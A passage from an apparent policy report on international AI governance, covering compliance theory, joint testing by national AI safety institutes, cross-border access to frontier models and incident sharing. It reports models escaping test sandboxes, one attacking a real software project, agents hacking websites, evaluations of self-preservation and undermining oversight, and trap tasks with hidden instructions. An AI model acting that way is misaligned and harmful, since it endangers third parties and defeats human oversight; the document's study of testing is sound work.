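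The enforcement school would gain support if well-staffed governments and companies filed routine reports on time but withheld embarrassing ones, and if they reported more once detection became more likely or penalties rose. Downs and colleagues also expect enforcement to grow stronger as rules become more demanding. They find this pattern in the world trade system, whose members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and also made it much harder for a losing party to block retaliation.

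### More members or more demanding rules

If some states will find it hard to keep a demanding promise, the others can ask less of everyone or leave those states out. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group may achieve more in total because its members can set a stricter standard and enforce it. This may explain why large agreements are often shallow. However, Downs and colleagues say they are not sure that states face this trade-off.

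Chayes and Chayes prefer to start with nearly every country and light obligations, then increase the obligations as members gain experience. This gives poorer countries time to build the offices and laws they need. The risk is that every later increase needs the consent of members who joined because the agreement was easy.

For AI, a small group makes most sense when its members can do useful work without the outsiders. A few institutes with similar laws and security clearances could compare detailed test methods without waiting for a hundred governments to agree. A small group is less suited to sharing incident warnings, because if one of the leading AI countries is missing, the others miss warnings that only it could send, and it misses theirs. An exchange that includes both the United States and China may therefore have to be limited to shallow commitments, at least at first, to keep both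 of them in.

### Soft law as a first step or a substitute

Shaffer and Pollack summarise an influential case for soft law that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made in 2000. Abbott and Snidal call an agreement softer when it is less binding, less precise, or gives less authority to an outside body such as a court. This is broader than the usual definition, which considers only whether an agreement is binding. Soft agreements are easier to negotiate, intrude less on a state's control over sensitive matters, and are easier to change when the facts are uncertain. Abbott and Snidal think states often prefer them for these reasons, and not just because they can't agree on a treaty.

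Other defenders of soft law add that governments may attempt deeper cooperation when they don't have to worry about enforcement. This contradicts the tariff model, in which deeper cooperation needs a stronger threat, but each claim could be true of different tasks. A government may share an unfinished test method more freely if no court can hold it to the result, but having no penalties also makes it easier to hide an accident.

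Abbott and Snidal describe several ways cooperation can strengthen over time. A general agreement can acquire detailed rules, a small club can admit more members, and a non-binding instrument can lead to binding commitments. By using a voluntary instrument, governments may learn which definitions work and whether their partners are reliable.

Ozone policy is a well-known example of gradual strengthening. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research, information and domestic policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by that year. The Vienna Convention was already a binding treaty, so this example shows a vague agreement becoming precise rather than a voluntary one becoming law.

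It is also unclear how much difference the agreements themselves made. Downs and colleagues cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the Protocol recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Chayes and Chayes note that scientists were becoming more certain about the damage to the ozone layer during those years. The early agreement may have prepared governments to act, or the growing evidence may have persuaded them regardless.

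Shaffer and Pollack warn that states sometimes also use soft law to weaken binding rules they dislike, especially when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden. In AI, governments may not have written the threatened rule yet. A company or government that opposes mandatory testing can argue that a voluntary pledge makes legislation unnecessary, and the pledge may then replace the law instead of preparing for it.

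Cooperation can also suffer when states expect soft rules to harden into binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when soft rules begin to have consequences elsewhere, states bargain over them more strategically and lose some of the benefit of open discussion. If a government expects its voluntary incident report to become evidence in a later legal dispute, reporting becomes riskier and sharing is harder to sustain.

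### What the record should show

If these theories are right, common formats and definitions should spread fairly easily, even between rivals, once large developers or governments adopt them. Most of the disagreement should come before adoption, over whose format to use. If institutes adopted a low-effort common format and then abandoned it without finding a better one, that would count against the theories.

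Members should readily exchange research plans, methods and reassuring results, but say less about their own failures, particularly those that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Journalists or independent researchers would then often reveal serious incidents before members reported them through the official channel. If members regularly and promptly reported embarrassing incidents that nobody else could have found, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

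Enforcement should matter most where parties benefit from withholding information. Penalties should do little to spread a test format, but a good deal to encourage reporting of stolen model weights or a test result that could delay a launch. Statistical studies and field experiments can help separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of limited capacity. If a country introduced inspections and fines, and companies that already had enough trained staff began to report many more incidents, the managerial school would struggle to explain the increase.

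## Joint testing by government institutes and companies

In October and November 2024, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly to test Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They mainly wanted to learn how several governments could test a model together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Anyone could already download the model, and the testers thought at least two of their three tests were probably too easy for it.

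### The Network's three exercises

For this first exercise, the three institutes used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. All three gave the model school maths problems (GSM8K) and reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD2.0). Some of the reading questions have no answer in the text, which tests whether the model will invent one. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

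Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025, and every member of the Network except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers used about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). Another model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked the grades.

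On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Both models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half of these prompts. The models were usually slightly safer in English, but on privacy their acceptance rates in English were 8 to 14 percentage points lower than in the best other language.

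The same nine members published a third exercise in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. It covered agents, models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

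The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These rates are far lower than in the earlier chatbot tests, but they partly measure competence. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and could fail a harmless one by refusing or by being unable to use the tools.

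UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models the same hacking challenges, then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. The testers also found that the agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

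The Network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise for its wider membership by December 2026, but Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work.

### Why two institutes get different scores

A model's score depends on many things besides the model, including the questions. When the Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers in the second exercise, it found that one prompt meant to test copyright violation concerned T.S. Eliot's poems. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a Canadian grader had no reason to penalise a model for helping. Translation can cause similar problems when it leaves English names in a foreign text or misses a cultural reference.

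Next, the testers write a prompt. On the reading test in the first exercise, Llama scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. The British and Singaporean testers gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporeans added four worked examples. The Americans gave no examples but wrote more detailed instructions, refined them for this test and had the model reason step by step. All three scores are legitimate, but the American one is probably closest to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what a casual user would see.

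Then the testers choose settings for the model and decide how to read its answers. Temperature, for example, controls how random the answers are. In the third exercise, one model became less accurate on hacking tasks as its temperature rose, while the other's accuracy hardly changed, so testing both at the same temperature could put one at a disadvantage.

Even when institutes agree on the prompt, their software can produce different scores. On the maths test, the American and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same eight worked examples, yet it scored 96.4% in the United States and 89.9% in Singapore. When the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. A model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if the software cuts it off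 too early or doesn't recognise the format of its answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Testing agents adds another source of variation, because testers also have to build the tools and the simulated office the agent works in. Korea and Singapore agreed on 11 scenarios and ran each one ten times on each of three models, but built their test environments separately. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results below. A safety check is untriggered if the agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked the data.

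| Model | Runs with no mistakes or leaks, Singapore | Same, Korea | Untriggered safety checks, Singapore | Same, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in set-up and in the software that connects each model to its tools. For example, both institutes had another model play the user, but in Korea the agent had to call this "user" as a tool, while in Singapore the software made the agent and the "user" take turns. The institutes did not isolate the effect of each difference. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) write in the project's full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, that the two teams kept such differences on purpose, to observe the same problem under different conditions.

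Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, which would be enough for a government that only wanted to know which model was best. But if a rule required, say, at least 30% of runs to be free of mistakes and leaks, model A would pass Singapore's test and fail Korea's.

Institutes often use a model to grade the answers because human graders are slow and expensive, but the model's grades don't always match human grades. In the second exercise, they differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model gave practical advice with a few warnings. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warnings, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. In the third exercise, the two grading models' assessments of the agents' work differed from human assessments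 in about 23% and 28% of cases.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

By October 2025, the institutes were paying less attention to theoretical dangers and more to security risks such as malicious use. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of Korea's institute, described this shift in an interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) and said that collaboration remained strong despite changes in US policy. In December, the American institute, CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego. They removed "safety" from the Network's name, made the science of measurement its focus and chose the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

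UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points that the Network's members agreed on and the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and match its conditions to that purpose. They should check the quality of their work, for instance by reading samples of the model's answers, and estimate how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each test separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can understand.

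The members left open whether every test should start from a theory of how the model might cause harm, and which tests to run first when money and staff are short. They also had not agreed on a method for testing a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it, how strict a common report template should be, or which information evaluators should share. The last two questions matter most for joint work, because an institute can hardly rely on a partner's results if the partner hasn't decided how much to tell it.

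The United States has had considerable influence on the common methods, even though it missed two of the three exercises. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and said that it reflected much of CAISI's own work. NIST added that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument that powerful countries have an advantage when states choose a common standard.

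The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when it met in Seoul in July. The guidance builds on a NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It deals sensibly with several of the problems from the joint exercises. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best that model can do. They should also compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

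The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the views that some members have published on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as data on biological or cyber threats. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The members plan to focus on agents next.

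### What the bilateral agreements promise

Several institutes have also signed bilateral agreements. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gives the full terms of one from March 2026. The two sides "may" exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations. They must name contacts within 30 days and write a joint work plan within 180 days, but the memorandum provides no money and does not authorise them to share classified information. It creates no legally binding obligations, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

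Britain and Australia signed a similar memorandum in May, when Australia was still setting up its institute. The two institutes "aim to" share information on emerging capabilities and risks and to do joint research, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada and South Korea signed a memorandum in July, and the announcement uses firmer wording. Their institutes "will exchange information" on risks, tools and evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), but the announcement does not specify any results that either institute must hand over.

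Britain and Canada renewed an older partnership in October. They plan regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, and will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This resembles Thurnherr's advice that an institute might tell a trusted ally what it would withhold from the Network. But the two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They made a more concrete promise in 2024, that the British institute would share its priority access to a national computing resource for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*.

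Nothing the governments have published about these agreements obliges an institute to share a test result. The agreements may still be useful, because officials who already have a contact and a work plan can start a joint test faster, and staff exchanges could spread the practical knowledge that written guidance leaves out. But a government gives up very little by signing one, so the growing number of agreements is weak evidence that the institutes will share anything they find difficult to disclose.

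### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

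According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

A company that tests a rival's models can find problems that the rival's own tests miss, and publishing the results makes those problems harder to ignore. But this exercise had limits. The two companies used different tests, so their results don't form a single comparison. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that they relaxed some safety filters and looked for the worst things the models might do, without trying to recreate real use. Both companies volunteered and already tested their own models, so their openness is weak evidence of what a reluctant developer would do.

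The models were also already on the market. OpenAI (2025) reported large improvements in areas such as flattery and hallucination in GPT-5, which it released after the tests, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's findings led to them.

### Whether anyone has relied on the results

There is no clear public case of a government relying on another government's test result instead of running its own, or of a joint exercise changing a decision to release a model. The Network's exercises were hardly designed for either purpose. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the reports on the second and third do not show which model received which score, so a regulator could not tell from them which model to worry about.

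The closest example of countries relying on another country's test results came in April 2026, after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That interest falls short of accepting the institute's conclusions.

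Joint work has changed how the institutes test. After the second exercise, they used two grading models instead of one and recorded more than whether an answer was acceptable. In the third, they noticed that much of the test data was obviously fake, with phone numbers like 123-45678-9, and that agents tended to assume they were in a simulation. Korea and Singapore then made their scenarios more realistic. The institutes explicitly drew on lessons from the earlier exercises, though they might have made some of these improvements alone.

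Defenders of the Network can reasonably argue that governments need common testing methods before they accept each other's results. The Korean and Singaporean results support this argument. A government that had accepted either institute's figure for model A, without knowing how the other institute had built its test, could have badly misjudged the model. Mutual recognition would have been premature in 2024, and it is still premature for agents.

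This defence will weaken if the institutes keep choosing the easier problems. They had largely reconciled their maths scores by debugging their code together before the Network first met. The Network's first guidance came more than a year and a half later. It mainly covered that kind of test and left out tests of agents, on which two institutes had recently obtained very different scores. For simple tests, at least, the institutes could already try relying on each other's results on a small scale. Two of them could divide a set of tests on a public model, accept each other's results and repeat a random sample to check.

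## Access to frontier models across borders, 2024 to 2026

Institutes from three governments tested Llama 3.1 together without needing permission, because Meta had already published its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so an institute that wants to examine one before launch has to persuade the company to give it access. In 2026, foreign institutes found that the US government might object too.

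### What the companies agreed to

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Each company promised the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

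CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and testers need to find out what a criminal could get from it by breaking the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. NIST says they have encouraged voluntary product improvements but gives no examples.

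UK AISI's access also rests on voluntary agreements. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said that the government would make the agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In June 2026, Parliament was still waiting for the promised AI bill, and a minister told members that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

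The British institute has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This difference gives developers who want a thorough test good reason to go to the British institute.

It is hard to tell how often developers refuse access to their models. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore hear mostly about tests whose results someone chose to publish. The one refusal known in detail became public because the model was famous.

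### Mythos and the export order, April to June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

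Most EU authorities had little contact with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's had opened talks with the company, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The agencies lacked access, but it is unclear from their answers how many had asked for it and been turned down. The Decoder blames a shortage of technical expertise more than hostility on either side. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and could pay above normal civil service rates, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to fill important posts.

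After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) dates the offer to late May, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it to early June. The two sides were still negotiating the terms when the US government intervened.

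On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers, on a voluntary basis, to show certain models to the US government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export and threatened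 financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The reasons for the order are less certain than its terms. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a way to bypass a model's safeguards. An unnamed official told Axios that another company claimed to have broken Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release.

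On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Chatham House and the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five US senators, both give this date. Some news reports put the change in July, probably because Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The order lasted eighteen days, but it worried other governments. Kim Myuhng-joo of the Korean institute said that at a July meeting in Seoul, delegates from several national institutes asked to see relevant US government information earlier if Washington planned similar restrictions (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

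### The withheld model and the White House request, September to November 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model before launch but UK AISI had not, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute in this way.

The public record supports the main claim. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to a set of American organisations, and Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Neither the announcement nor the letter explains who made the decision. But Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, the Greek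 news site Enikos reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This suggests that Anthropic did not feel free to choose its partners alone.

On 10 September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic had first offered the EU access. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior US official. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg, according to Business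 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore fairly well attested, but neither its wording nor the framework for reviewing models under the June order is public. Two weeks earlier, an alliance of advocacy groups had asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Only a few weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American testers had seen that model first, or the policy was less strict than the official described.

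On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan was more careful in a speech the next day, saying that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, and that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes, so he did not have to explain how access had been restored. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

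In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that UK AISI and the private evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested that model before release. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the refusal was a single decision or a policy. By that measure it was a single decision, although the institute could be confident of access to the next model only after weeks of talks, a royal reception for AI developers in Scotland and a change of position in Washington.

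### OpenAI and the embedded evaluators

OpenAI was more open with European governments in these months. It gave GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI, and it had already given ENISA its latest models, including Astra, when the agency finally received Mythos 5 from Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Astra was a model for the general public, while Mythos 5.1 was a restricted version with relaxed safeguards, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes. Mythos 5.1 was therefore more dangerous to share, and it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI simply cared more about outside testing. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it in June to restrict the model to a small group of government-approved partners.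 This was the first time that the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a later CNBC report that both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

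Private evaluators gained much closer access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Those evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

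An evaluator who works inside a company can learn how it trains and monitors its models, which a visiting evaluator testing a finished model to a deadline mostly cannot. But each company chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them, so the arrangement only partly addresses the concern about lenient testers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised in 2023. It also gives foreign governments no access of their own. They would rely on what a private organisation decides to publish, minus anything removed by the company being evaluated.

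### Reasons to restrict access, and the replies

A model that can break into networks becomes more dangerous as more people can use it, and every organisation that holds a copy or a login is another target for thieves. Vetting users and controlling the computers they work on reduces these risks.

This argument is stronger against selling a model to thousands of customers than against lending it to one allied institute. Chatham House adds that restrictions cannot fully stop such abilities from spreading, and that holding back a finished model does not slow the development of the next. Attackers can also do a lot with models already on sale. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.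 Still, RUSI accepts that the best closed models have at times been decisively better at attack, so a delay of some months may be worth having.

American officials gave a more specific reason: they wanted to secure US systems before other countries received the models. That could justify a short delay, but it is a weaker reason to exclude allies, who have systems to repair too. In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune.

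Testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a UK AISI test and attacked a real software project. AISI has since investigated the incident. Developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed four in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, and the US Senate letter describes OpenAI models that escaped an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. These incidents are a reason for stricter conditions wherever anyone tests such a model, but not for preferring American testers to British ones.

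The argument from national advantage is harder to answer because it doesn't assume anyone is careless. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to The Next Web, he called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

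The five senators replied, in effect, that the policy defeats its own purpose, because customers and allies who may lose an American model overnight will plan around that risk and can turn to cheap Chinese models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected on safety grounds because UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so a model that skips it is examined less well. Other governments have a further reason to want their own tests, since they would rather not depend on a company's claims or on classified American assessments, as the Washington think tank CEPA observes.

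### A legal right to test

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson from the Mythos 5.1 episode. He wrote that governments should make testing compulsory, because an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,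 whichever is higher.

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have publicly used its power to evaluate a model. ENISA, a separate agency, obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation about five weeks after the powers took effect. The threat of a formal demand may have helped, but the talks had begun months earlier and there is no public evidence either way.

The right also has gaps where pre-release access matters most. It applies only to providers that place a model on the EU market, but Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, gave this as the reason the EU was sidelined in April. EU guidelines count some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. The AI Office might therefore have had a case in April if its powers had been in force.

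Legal power may also make developers less willing to cooperate. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, which is probably partly why companies have shown it so much. A European right of access also cannot override an American export order. A company subject to both would have to break one government's law, obtain a licence, or withdraw the model from Europe.

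### What a refusal cost

Anthropic suffered no visible consequences for withholding Mythos 5.1. It had broken no law, and the British government did not criticise it, stressing that UK AISI still worked closely with the company. The only formal penalties in the affair were those Anthropic had faced in June if it let foreigners use its models.

A comparison with the repeated game of incident reporting helps explain Britain's silence. In that game, each side could punish the other by withholding its own reports. UK AISI can withhold little except its testing, and refusing to test Anthropic's next model would have hurt the institute and the public more than the company. The institute's influence comes mainly from being useful to developers, which was enough to win access in April but not in September.

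This case involves only one company and one home government, so it cannot show how common refusals are or how a Chinese developer would treat a foreign institute. It is also not possible to say how far Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 by its own choice and how far it was following the US government's wishes. This mattered little to UK AISI, which needed both to consent.

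## Incident alerts, company reports and pledges in AI

By November 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After such an incident, governments and other companies depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### A common form for incidents

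A warning is easier to act on if the sender and the recipient describe events in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, a form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. Some fields cover what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and the industry. Others cover the data, the model and the task it was performing.

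The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. It calls an event an "AI hazard" if harm is plausible but has not happened yet. The US–China channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would cover only events that need an urgent, large-scale response. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty face recognition would therefore be an incident for the OECD but would not qualify for the channel. A theft of model weights might justify alerting Beijing immediately, but the OECD would class it as a hazard until somebody used the weights to do harm.

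The OECD's form has some influence. In September 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to align with the OECD's work when it drafted guidance on the serious incidents that companies must report under the AI Act. Elmgren and Koh suggest that Washington and Beijing could use the form as a starting point for their own template. But the OECD can't require anyone to fill it in, and its incident monitor relies mainly on news stories, so it mostly records events already public.

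### What companies tell each other

Companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement on sharing information. It covers vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to misuse a model; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has not publicly described any penalty for a member that withholds this information.

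The clearest known example of sharing concerns a commercial threat. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. A company loses little by reporting such an attempt, because it is the victim and the others are probably targets too. In the repeated game of incident reporting, the cost to the sender, c, would be close to zero.

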